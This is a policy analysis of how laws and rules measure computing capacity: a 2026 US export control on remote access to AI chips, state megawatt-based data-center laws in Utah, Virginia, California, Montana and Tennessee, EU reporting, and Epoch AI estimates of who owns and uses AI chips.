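The licence requirement appears to leave out data centers in the United States, whose operators the 2024 proposal would have covered. The Bureau's explanation covers data centers "wherever located", but the Bureau describes its target as data centers overseas, and a delivery from one American city to another is not an export. The requirement covers the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, which the 2024 proposal left out, because the rule applies to the chips, whatever the provider's nationality.

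As in the 2024 proposal, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The Bureau also expects data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence", which includes finding out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. A chip seller may be several steps from the final user, since it might sell to a server manufacturer, which sells to an operator, which rents to a reseller. Each of them has to judge what the data center will eventually do.

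The control covers advanced chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. An American chip remains controlled when it is built into a foreign server. US export rules normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster reports that companies cannot use this exemption if there is knowledge of a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain.

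The Bureau can still license a rental that exceeds the threshold. It reviews applications case by case, so it can approve a large data center for one Chinese company and refuse a smaller one for another.

### Whose access counts

The test for customers depends on the location of the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, not its staff. If Customer B rented through a subsidiary in California, the subsidiary would still be covered because its parent is in China. The 2024 proposal would have treated the same subsidiary as a U.S. person. The Shanghai office of an American company is not a covered customer under this test, although other export rules may apply to it.

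In the Bureau's text, the customers have their headquarters in the embargoed countries, of which there are more than 20, but the data center can be anywhere abroad, such as Japan or Norway. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead places the affected data centers in the embargoed countries.

Some companies are still difficult to classify. A Singapore company that is 30 percent owned by Chinese investors has no Chinese parent in the ordinary sense, but the required checks also cover indirect ownership and control. A company that moves its head office from Beijing to Singapore but keeps most of its engineers in China is also hard to classify, because "headquartered" can refer to the registered office or to the place where managers make decisions.

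The phrase "direct or indirect" covers resale more clearly than the 2024 proposal did. If a Singaporean reseller rents 904 GPUs and sublets them to Customer B, B has indirect access to all 904, even if there is a second reseller in between. However, the operator may not know about B, and its liability depends on what it knows.

"To or for" also seems to include work done on a customer's behalf. A developer in Norway that uses 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese company provides computing power for that company, even if the company never logs in to a server. It is less clear whether the phrase covers selling chatbot answers to a Chinese company. The company cannot choose what the chips compute, but it can occupy hundreds of GPUs if it buys enough answers. The Bureau's explanation mentions "training or running" advanced models, which supports counting such a service, but it emphasizes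 access to chips through cloud computing, which supports excluding it.

### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

With the H100's TPP of 15,832, the calculation is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758

The 758 H100s would fill about 95 eight-GPU servers and draw a little over one megawatt at the example cluster's 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. At full speed with dense 8-bit numbers, they would need 77 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. The 2023 US order required reports only for clusters at least about 67 times as large, and the draft treaty's limit is 16 H100s.

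As chips get faster, fewer are needed to reach the threshold. With twice the TPP per chip, about 379 would be enough. The rule limits processing power rather than the number of GPUs, so a fixed threshold becomes stricter relative to new hardware every year.

Measuring in TPP avoids most of the 2023 order's ambiguity about a chip's speed. What remains uncertain is which chips to include.

### Customer B and linked data centers

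Suppose the example cluster's two sites are both in Japan, so that the American chips there are subject to the rule. Customer B rents 504 GPUs at Site 1 and 400 at Site 2:

504 × 15,832 = 7,979,328

400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800

B has about 8.0 million TPP at one site and 6.3 million at the other. Neither site exceeds 12 million, but together they have 14.3 million, so whether the operator needs a licence depends on whether the sites count as one.

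The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites whose network lets them share resources, spread work among themselves and copy data, so that they operate "as a unified whole". Unlike the 2023 order and its successors, which used network speed as a criterion, this test depends on what the network does, and the law firm's description gives no minimum speed.

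Whether Site 1 and Site 2 are linked depends on how the operator uses the private network between them. If the operator's software moves virtual machines between the sites and starts new ones wherever there is room, the sites share resources and balance workloads, so they are probably linked. If the network only carries a nightly backup, the sites replicate data but may not share resources or balance workloads. The word "and" in the description suggests that a link needs all three functions, though the list could also describe integrated systems in general.

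It may also matter who connects the machines. The operator could run the two sites separately while B joins its own virtual machines over the internet for one training run. B would then have a single system of 904 GPUs, but the operator might not consider the facilities linked. A test based on the operator's network is easier for the operator to apply, but one based on the customer's use would be closer to the Bureau's stated aim of limiting access to large volumes of computing power.

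If two unrelated companies owned the sites, B would still have 904 GPUs. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, sharing a customer would not alone link the data centers, and the operators might not know about each other's contracts. The older export limits had a similar problem because they rated computers separately even when a buyer connected them.

Large cloud companies face the opposite problem, since they may run dozens of data centers as one system. If a company has 30 linked data centers and each rents 30 H100s to Chinese customers, the total is 900 GPUs, or 14.2 million TPP, though each site provides only about half a million. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether the rule might count those sites together, and calls the method of aggregation a key issue for public comments.

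### One customer or all customers

It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each covered customer or to all of them together. Wiley refers to computing power above 12,000,000 TPP provided to "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, and Morrison Foerster to computing provided to "companies". The Bureau of Industry and Security uses both, with "companies" in its summary of the rule and "an entity" in its description of the new section. The difference may not be deliberate, because legal drafters often use the singular to include the plural.

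Suppose a second Chinese company, C, rents all 400 on-demand GPUs at Site 2. The figures are in millions of TPP:

| Customers counted | Site 1 | Site 2 | Both sites, if linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 8.0 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| C alone | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| B and C together | 8.0 | 12.7 | 20.6 |

If each customer counts separately, the operator exceeds the threshold only if the sites are linked. If all covered customers count together, Site 2 alone exceeds it, so the operator would need a licence even if the sites were not linked.

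The argument for counting each customer separately is that the rule is meant to prevent the training of very large models. Twenty unrelated Chinese firms with 40 H100s each have 12.7 million TPP in total, but none of them can train such a model on its share. Treating them as one firm with 800 GPUs would require a licence for much ordinary business.

The wording partly supports the combined count. The licence requirement concerns what a data center provides, and "aggregate" could refer to adding up customers as well as chips. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the rest, which treats those customers as one group. A combined count is also easier to check, since an official would not have to find out whether several customers are cooperating or share a parent. A compromise would be to count companies together only if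 they have the same ultimate parent.

A much broader reading would count all of a data center's computing power once it has any covered customer. Site 1's 1,200 GPUs have 19.0 million TPP, so even a Chinese customer with one GPU would bring the site under the rule. This reading is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's text, which refers to the computing power a data center provides to covered companies.

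The data center's total size may still matter because the licence requirement, read literally, applies to chips for use in a data center that exceeds the threshold, whichever customer will use them. If the two sites are linked, a supplier might need a licence to send eight new H100s to Site 1 for Customer A, even though Customer A has no connection to China.

### Peak, reserved and average access

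TPP is a rate, and it is the same whether a chip is busy or idle. The threshold therefore fits best with a count of the chips a customer can use at a given moment, although the Bureau refers to a "volume" of computing power, which sounds like an amount delivered over time.

This gives a clear answer for reserved capacity. Customer B has access to 904 GPUs even in a week when it uses only 600, because it can start using the others at any time. On-demand access is harder to count. A Chinese company with an account may be allowed to request hundreds of GPUs, but it has none until the operator assigns them. Counting every GPU it might request would resemble Oracle's argument that a program is installed wherever it could run.

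Part-time use creates larger differences. The table uses H100s and shows how far apart two plausible counts can be:

| What covered customers have | Higher count | Lower count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GPUs for 12 hours a day | 15.8 million TPP at the peak | 7.9 million on average |
| 30 percent of the processing time on 2,000 GPUs | 31.7 million if their jobs can use all the GPUs at once | 9.5 million in proportion to their share |
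| One of the seven parts of each of 496 GPUs | 7.9 million for the whole chips | 1.1 million for the parts |

An average would miss large, short projects. A company that rents 5,000 H100s for one month a year averages 417 over the year, or 6.6 million TPP. During that month, the chips could perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations at full speed, well over the EU threshold. If the purpose is to control who can train advanced models, this company matters more than one with 800 GPUs that mostly sit idle.

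A strict peak has the opposite fault. A customer that uses 800 H100s for a one-hour test has 12.7 million TPP for that hour, but the chips can perform fewer than 6 × 10^21 operations in that time, less than a thousandth of 10^25. Adding separate customers' peaks could also count the same hardware twice. If one Chinese company uses 1,000 GPUs by day and another uses them at night, their peaks add up to 31.7 million TPP, although the chips have only 15.8 million. Taking the highest combined total at any one moment avoids this.

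The lower count seems more sensible for a chip divided into parts, because a customer with one seventh of a GPU cannot use the other six sevenths, and someone else may be paying for them. But it would require the operator to prove how its software had divided every chip. Counting whole chips is less precise but requires less evidence.

### Changes after delivery and the 90-day period

A data center may have no Chinese customers when it receives its chips but acquire some later. The rule treats this change as a transfer. Under US export law, a change in an item's end use or end user can count as an "in-country" transfer even if the item stays in its rack. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, then needs a licence, even if they had no role in the original export.

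Suppose Customer B rents the 504 GPUs at Site 1 and, a year later, the 400 at Site 2, and the sites are linked. The operator exceeds the threshold on the day of the second rental, although no hardware has moved. Under the combined count, a new contract with Company C could have the same effect without any change to B's contract.

The rule names owners as well as operators, which could matter to companies that finance chips. In the example from the opening section, a finance company owns the GPUs and a cloud company runs them. The cloud company chooses the customers, so it is more likely to be considered the one making the transfer. The finance company may learn about the change only if its lease requires the cloud company to report it.

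A separate provision covers services that were already above the threshold before publication. Their data centers have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions", which matter most to operators that expect to buy more American chips.

Morrison Foerster also objects to the rule's assertions, which it calls "significant but contestable assertions", about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to dispute those assertions, because a licence for future services would not necessarily protect them from claims about past services.

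Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect may still arrive under the old rules within 30 days if they meet certain conditions. AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as December 21, 2026.

### The exception for recommendation systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose products or posts for each user. The Bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. Unlike the threshold, which is based on the number of chips, this exception depends on what the chips compute.

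If Customer B used 300 of its 904 GPUs for recommendations, the other 604 would have 9.6 million TPP. Leaving out the 300 exempt GPUs would put B below the threshold even if the sites were linked. If all 904 counted, B would stay above the threshold and only the 300 GPUs running recommendations would be exempt. The Bureau exempts these systems in its explanation but does not specify whether their GPUs count toward the threshold.

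Checking whether the exception applies is harder than counting chips, because the same GPUs can recommend videos one week and train a language model the next. An operator that cannot inspect the work would have to rely largely on what the customer says about it.

### Criticism, support and early effects

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the 132-page rule without asking for comments first, relying on its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rule already applies, though the public can comment until January 19, 2027. According to the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. BIS therefore has to interpret a threshold that it did not draft. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*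 (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

Supporters regard the change as overdue. The House Select Committee on the CCP's press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that China had exploited such loopholes "for years". The Bureau calls the control a logical extension of the existing ones and argues that large amounts of rented computing power can train and run models that help with weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. The argument for consistency is strong, because 1,000 H100s can train the same model whether a company buys or rents them. But that argument does not explain why the threshold is 12,000,000 TPP rather than half or twice as much.

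Some of the early effects come from another part of the rule, which requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American operator in Malaysia can therefore receive chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor, but it is still subject to the threshold for remote access.

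NVIDIA had put pressure on its customers before the rule. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, a condition that one person said would "definitely hurt business". Because this condition is based on revenue share and the government's threshold is based on TPP, an operator with 700 H100s, all rented to Chinese companies, would fail NVIDIA's test but stay below the threshold. A very large operator could pass NVIDIA's test and still exceed the threshold many times over.

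A week after the rule took effect, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) described a stricter policy, first reported by CNBC. Sellers of NVIDIA chips had told "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs, that they would not supply chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. The rule lets a data center serve such customers with up to 12,000,000 TPP without this licence, but these sellers allow none. One likely reason is that a seller who asks for a promise of no Chinese customers doesn't have to decide how to count shared chips, part-time use or linked sites.

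The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It also reported that NVIDIA had told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had put related loans on hold. These are early figures from one firm, and they do not separate the effects of the remote-access control from those of the new country licences. The halted shipments seem to result from the licences, since four of the five countries the licences cover are in Southeast Asia.

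SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train more of their models at home and use data centers abroad mainly to run them. The rule could still apply, because the Bureau is also concerned about computing power used to run advanced models, and the threshold is the same for both uses.

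## Laws that measure data centers by electric power

US state laws mostly measure data centers in megawatts, a unit that some private capacity contracts also use. A state can measure power without knowing what computing a site does, because the utility meters the site and the operator must request a connection before starting up. A power connection also stays in one place, whereas a virtual machine can move to another state overnight. States already regulate utilities and land use, so they have agencies and records they can use.

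Many of these laws are also about power itself. A utility that connects a 100-megawatt data center may need new power lines and generating capacity, and someone has to pay for them. The load on the grid is the same whether the chips are new or ten years old. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that higher electricity rates for large customers, which it calls "large load tariffs", start at 64 megawatts on average. Lawmakers use megawatt thresholds to plan grids, divide costs, control land use and raise money. A threshold can serve those purposes well even if it doesn't measure how much AI training a site can do.

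A figure in megawatts can mean the power a utility has agreed to supply, the highest load the site has reached, or the power rating of the computing equipment alone. A building's power usage effectiveness is its total energy use divided by the energy use of its computing equipment. The calculations below assume a ratio of 1.25, so the example cluster's 2.80 megawatts of IT power become 3.50 with cooling and electrical losses. Florida's 100-megawatt threshold counts only "critical IT load", according to Hiatt's *Data Center Growth*, a presentation posted on the Utah legislature's website. At a ratio of 1.25, a building that draws 110 megawatts would have only 88 megawatts of IT load and would not meet the threshold.

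### Utah's proposed categories

Utah's existing laws measure data centers by area or by electric power. Hiatt reports that a sales tax exemption applies from 150,000 square feet, while a 2025 utility law applies from 100 megawatts. On June 17, 2026, a legislative committee voted unanimously to open a bill file for a common definition, according to KPCW's *Utah lawmakers take first steps to regulate large-scale data centers* (2026).

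The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Definition (proposed)* (2026), which a committee heard on August 19, puts data centers of at least 10 but less than 100 megawatts in Category 1 and those of 100 megawatts or more in Category 2. Representative Paul Cutler argued that smaller data centers lack the "outsize impact" of those above 100 megawatts (quoted in Banta, 2026, *What counts as a large data center?*). A data center under construction in Eagle Mountain, with a planned capacity of 177 megawatts, would fall in Category 2.

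The proposal measures "electrical load capacity" as a sum:

contracted capacity from the utility + nameplate capacity of generators at the site

Nameplate capacity is the maximum output a generator is rated for. Without the second term, a data center that produced all its own power would have a capacity of zero. But the proposal does not exclude backup generators, so a data center with a 60-megawatt contract and 60 megawatts of diesel backup would have a capacity of 120 megawatts and fall into Category 2, even if it never used more than 60 megawatts at once.

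Several buildings count as one facility if they have common ownership, operation or control and run as an integrated system. They must share electrical service, cooling or water infrastructure, or a private network. The proposal sets no maximum distance, so an operator's data centers in two different cities might count as one facility if a private network links them. The test resembles the one for linked data centers in the November 2026 rule on remote access, but it suits Utah's purpose less well, because two linked 60-megawatt sites at opposite ends of the state still affect different neighbors and different parts of the grid.

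A planned Utah bill would require local officials to have policies on matters such as zoning, noise and heat before they approve a data center. The bill is not law; lawmakers were still drafting it on November 18, and Senator Chris Wilson said it would "be a while" before a full draft was ready (Banta, 2026, *Utahns don’t want data centers, but they are coming*).

### Virginia's tax on electricity used

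Virginia has taxed the electricity data centers use since July 1, 2026. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the rate is $0.011 per kilowatt-hour on all electricity a data center consumes, whether it buys the power or generates it. On June 30, 2026, Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the budget that created the tax, according to the law firm Williams Mullen's summary, *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). The tax ends on June 30, 2028 unless the legislature extends it.

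The law uses capacity only to decide which buildings are data centers. The definition refers to equipment that manages "at least one megawatt of capacity of electrical power and cooling", but it is unclear whether the cooling counts toward the megawatt. A building with 850 kilowatts for computers and 200 for cooling would be a data center, and therefore subject to the tax, only if it does. Above the threshold, the tax depends on all the electricity used at the site, including electricity for cooling.

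If both of the example cluster's sites were in Virginia and ran at full load all year, the tax would be:

3,500 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.011 = $337,260

That is about 1.9 cents per GPU-hour, or roughly 1 percent of the $2 that Customer A pays in the earlier example. If A leaves its GPUs idle, they use much less electricity and the tax falls, although A's rent stays the same.

The state's general fund can keep at most $600 million of the revenue each fiscal year. Operators get back the rest, minus administrative costs, in proportion to what they paid. At the full rate, consumption of about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or an average load of 6.2 gigawatts, raises $600 million. Consumption beyond that lowers the effective rate for all operators.

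The tax is meant to raise revenue. Earlier proposals would have ended a sales tax exemption for data center equipment, but lawmakers kept the exemption and taxed electricity instead. The electricity supplier adds the tax to its bill, so most operators need no new measuring equipment. Operators that generate their own power must file monthly tax returns and report their usage to the state's environmental agency every quarter, which the Uptime Institute, a data center research and advisory organization, lists among the law's administrative burdens.

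### California's change from 500 kilowatts to 10 megawatts

As introduced in January 2026, California's AB 1577 excluded facilities with less than 500 kilowatts of installed IT capacity, according to Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026). The final law set a much higher threshold. At the example cluster's 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, 500 kilowatts is about 357 GPUs.

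In June, the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications warned in its bill analysis, *AB 1577* (2026), that many hospitals, government offices and mid-sized businesses might count as data centers. The committee also doubted that all utilities had trouble planning for loads as small as 500 kilowatts, and suggested a threshold of 10 megawatts. The governor signed the bill with that threshold on September 21, 2026. It became Chapter 434 of that year's statutes and, under California's usual rule, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

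Both the threshold and what it measures have changed. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026) excludes facilities with an "electrical capacity" below 10 megawatts and no longer limits that capacity to IT equipment. If cooling counts, a 10-megawatt data center has about 8 megawatts for computing, enough to run about 5,700 GPUs. If only IT power counts, it can run about 7,100.

Operators above the threshold must report installed IT capacity in kilowatts, maximum load, total energy consumption and power usage effectiveness at least once a year, normally with monthly figures. They do not have to report the number or models of their chips. The law also exempts publicly funded research facilities, so a state university's supercomputer could be far above 10 megawatts and not appear in the data.

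The bill's author, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wanted the reports because California did not know how many data centers it had or how much electricity they used. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the details could reveal a facility's "technology configurations" and "workload characteristics". The objection has some merit, although power data, like a cloud provider's own records, would be only weak evidence of what the computers were doing. The final law lets the state energy commission publish the reports only in anonymized and aggregated form.

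### Counting servers as well as power

The European Union uses a threshold of 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators above it report their energy use and installed IT power in kilowatts, along with storage capacity in petabytes and a separate figure for server capacity.

Operators calculate server capacity by adding up their servers' performance scores. The scores come from figures that manufacturers must publish under EU ecodesign rules, which rely on a standard set of test programs. A server that does more work in the tests gets a higher score, so replacing old machines can raise a data center's server capacity while its power stays the same. The EU's report is therefore more informative than a count of megawatts alone, but the score has no physical unit and cannot be converted directly into FLOP/s or TPP.

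It also suits ordinary servers better than AI servers, because the tests exercise the CPUs, memory and drives but not the GPUs. Two servers with the same CPUs can have similar scores even if one also contains eight H100s. For the example cluster, the total would mostly reflect the CPUs in its 250 servers. Leaseweb's current definition of compute capacity similarly leaves out GPUs.

Combining servers and power creates a different problem in another California bill, AB 2619, which can leave a large AI data center outside every category. Caltech's restatement of the bill as introduced in February 2026 lists three types of data center. The largest type needs more than 10,000 servers and more than 25 megawatts, and the middle type can have at most 25 megawatts. An AI data center with 5,000 eight-GPU servers would draw 56 megawatts at the example cluster's rate. It would have too few servers for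 the largest type and draw too much power for the middle one, so it would fit none of the three. The categories fit data centers full of smaller machines, where 10,000 servers might well draw 25 megawatts.

### The example cluster at 1.7 and 1.1 megawatts

In the example cluster, Site 1 has 1.68 megawatts of IT power and Site 2 has 1.12 megawatts. The table applies each threshold as if both sites were located where that threshold applies.

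| Rule | Threshold | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, proposed | 10 MW, contracted power plus on-site generation | Below | Below |
| Virginia, in force | 1 MW of power and cooling | Taxed | Taxed |
| California, as introduced | 500 kW of installed IT capacity | Reports | Reports |
| California, as enacted | 10 MW of electrical capacity | Below | Below |
| European Union | 500 kW of installed IT power | Reports | Reports |

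In Utah, the private network could make the sites one facility. Its capacity would be 7 megawatts, counting 3.5 megawatts under contract and the same amount of backup generation, which is still too small for Category 1. If the sites are abroad and linked, however, Customer B's share of the same cluster, 1.27 megawatts of IT power, can be enough to require a US export licence under the November 2026 rule. The export threshold is much lower because 2,000 GPUs matter a good deal for training AI models but have little effect on a state's electricity grid.

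### One megawatt with two generations of chips

To estimate processing power from a utility contract, an analyst has to subtract the power that goes to cooling and losses, divide the rest by the power each server needs, and multiply the resulting number of servers by the speed of each. The last two steps depend on the hardware.

NVIDIA sells complete eight-GPU servers under the name DGX. It lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for the H100 version and about 14.3 for the version with the newer B200. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, compared with 15,832 for the H100. One megawatt is enough for the following, leaving out the network between the servers:

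| | DGX H100 | DGX B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 98 | 69 |
| GPUs | 784 | 552 |
| Total TPP | 12.4 million | 19.9 million |

The newer hardware provides 60 percent more processing power from the same megawatt, with 30 percent fewer GPUs. A regulator who compared the two halls by electric power or number of GPUs would misjudge their relative processing power. The error from using electric power can be much larger, because a megawatt can also supply storage equipment or old servers without GPUs.

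The value of the equipment varies too. Banta reports that Cutler's presentation in Utah put the taxes from a 250-megawatt data center at more than $25 million a year, but that they could reach nearly $70 million depending on the condition of the chips and other equipment.

Electric power is more useful as an upper limit on a site's computing capacity than as a measure of it. Investigators who know how much power a site can draw and how efficient the best available chips are can estimate the most computing it could do. They also know where to look, because a 100-megawatt connection is hard to hide. They would need an inventory of the chips to find out how much computing capacity is installed.

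### Who is responsible in a shared building

In a colocation data center, customers install their own servers and rent the space, power and cooling. If Customer A owned its 75 servers at Site 1 and the operator only ran the building, A would own 600 GPUs, while the operator's utility account would cover the electricity for all 1,200 at the site.

Virginia's law treats anyone who "owns, operates, or occupies" a data center as an operator, which includes both companies. If there are several operators, the one responsible for paying the utility account owes the tax on the electricity delivered through it. In this example, the building operator owes the tax, even though A's GPUs use half of the IT power. If A had its own utility account, A would owe the tax on its share. Williams Mullen advises companies to check whether their customer agreements allocate the tax appropriately. An operator with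 a fixed-price contract might otherwise have to absorb the tax on its tenants' electricity.

California requires whoever oversees daily operations for the entire facility to report, regardless of who rents space or owns equipment there. The operator of a 12-megawatt building must therefore report even if each of its six tenants uses only 2 megawatts. The operator can measure each tenant's power use but may have to ask tenants about the capacity of their equipment. The law also forbids officials from disclosing an individual data center customer's energy consumption, so the published figures will not show which tenants have the most capacity.

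Utah's proposal is less clear, because a "facility" can be a building or a portion of one. If two tenants each operated 60 megawatts of a 120-megawatt building, the building could be one Category 2 data center or two in Category 1. The proposed definitions assign no duties to owners, operators or tenants, so the rest of the bill would have to settle this.

Billing by utility account avoids the multiple counting that occurs with virtual processors. The electricity passes through the meter once, however many times a tenant divides and resells its machines. Virginia can collect its tax without identifying the final users, whom the operator paying the bill may not know.

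### Montana's right to compute

Montana's SB 212, which became law in 2025, establishes a right to use computing power. According to MultiState's summary, the law defines computational resources to include any "tools, technologies, systems, or infrastructure", digital or analog, that help with computing or with processing, storing, transmitting or using information. That definition covers an H100, a data center's network cables, a pocket calculator and arguably a filing cabinet.

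Such a definition suits a law meant to protect people from government restrictions, though it would be useless as a reporting threshold because it has no unit and leaves almost nothing out. Any state restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and a broad definition keeps officials from avoiding that test by regulating the cables instead of the computers. Legislators also didn't need to choose between physical and logical allocation, because the operator's servers and a tenant's virtual machines both qualify and the law protects use as well as ownership.

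### Half of a facility's output for public benefit

In December 2025, a Tennessee legislator filed a bill that would have regulated what large data centers compute. According to BillTrack50's *TN HB1461*, operators of high performance computing facilities would have had to devote 50 percent of their "computing and data processing output" to a public benefit. The site's automated summary describes such a facility as one that uses "over fifty megawatts of power monthly". A megawatt is already a rate, so "monthly" makes the threshold unclear. At the example cluster's power use per GPU, a load of 50 megawatts would be about 35,700 GPUs, while 50 megawatt-hours a month would be 49 GPUs running constantly.

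The summary gives no way to measure half of the output. An operator could set aside half of its chips, half of its GPU-hours or enough capacity for half of the calculations. Suppose an operator has 30,000 H100s and 30,000 B200s in one facility, which together need about 92 megawatts by NVIDIA's figures. The operator gives all the H100s to public projects, which keep them busy 40 percent of the time. Commercial customers keep the B200s busy 80 percent of the time. Both kinds of chip run at the same fraction of their top speed when busy.

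| What counts | Share for public benefit |
|---|---|
| Chips set aside | 50% |
| Hours in which the chips are busy | 33% |
| Calculations performed | 18% |

The word "output" fits the last measure best, because an idle chip produces nothing. This measure is also the hardest to audit, because an auditor has to know what each job did and how efficiently it ran. The operator of a colocation building would often not know this and could not order its tenants to run their jobs differently.

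The purpose of each job would be just as hard to judge. The summary describes a public benefit as any positive impact, including economic impact, on people, businesses or communities in Tennessee. A commercial chatbot that helps a Memphis company write its invoices might qualify. If the definition is read that broadly, many operators could claim to comply without changing anything. A stricter reading would require officials to decide which uses of a computer are good for the state.

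The bill failed in a House subcommittee on March 4, 2026, with two votes for and six against, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1461*. Its companion bill, listed in FastDemocracy's *SB 1832*, did not pass the Senate, and the legislature has since ended its session.

Tennessee did pass a law that year that makes the owners of data centers needing at least 50 megawatts pay for the infrastructure upgrades required to supply that power, News From The States reports. Utilities can still help pay if the upgrades benefit other customers or follow the normal rules for large customers. Officials can apply the law by looking at the power a data center has requested and the bill for the new equipment, without asking what its chips compute.

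## Estimates of who holds the world's AI chips

No agency keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate who has them from sales figures, company accounts, press reports and cloud companies' websites. Their results depend on whether they assign a rented chip to its owner, its tenant or its host country, since each has some claim to it.

### Chips sold and chips running

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing power. Its *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the major designers have sold, by model and by quarter. The first release, in January 2026, covered NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Because exact sales numbers are often secret, the estimates rely on financial reports and analysts.

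The estimates are in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak rate of dense 8-bit operations divided by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion per second. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Like TPP, the unit does not account for memory or networking.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative AI chip sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Not all of them were running, because NVIDIA records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation can then take months. If chips start running one quarter after the sale, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. With a two-quarter lag, the figure is about 12 million.

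### Dividing the sales among owners

NVIDIA does not publish a list of its customers' purchases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group reconstructs one. NVIDIA has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each company's part. For Meta, the analysts' average was 9.5 percent of NVIDIA's total revenue in 2024. Data center products made up 88 percent of that revenue, so Meta's share of them was:

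9.5 / 0.88 = 10.8 percent

For 2025, Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13 percent because Meta's capital spending had grown quickly. It also assumed that the largest buyers pay 5 to 10 percent less per chip, so it estimated that they hold 3 to 6 percent more chips than their share of revenue implies. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are easier to assign to an owner, since nearly all of them stay with the company that ordered them.

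Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with around a quarter of all computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share comes from its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

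The uncertainty varies a lot between owners. CoreWeave publishes its power capacity and has disclosed how many GPUs it had at the end of 2024, so the estimate of its working fleet at the end of 2025 has a narrow range. The estimate is 781,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 758,000 to 805,000. Those disclosures also imply 1.47 kilowatts of IT power per H100 or H200, close to the example cluster's 1.4. Epoch AI had less information about Amazon and Google. It gave both the same share of NVIDIA's 2025 sales, about 9 percent, and acknowledges that the split between them may have changed.

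Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns ownership informally rather than by strict legal or financial criteria. It credits rented chips to the cloud company, even if one AI developer uses them exclusively for years. It also credits all of the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis to the AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, although outside investors own part of the data center. The figures therefore don't show which company lists the chips as assets on its balance sheet.

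### Dividing them among users

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a separate estimate of the computing power that five American developers use to do research and to train and run their models. The figures below come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column lists the companies that own most of the chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90 percent interval | Main owners of the chips |
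|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

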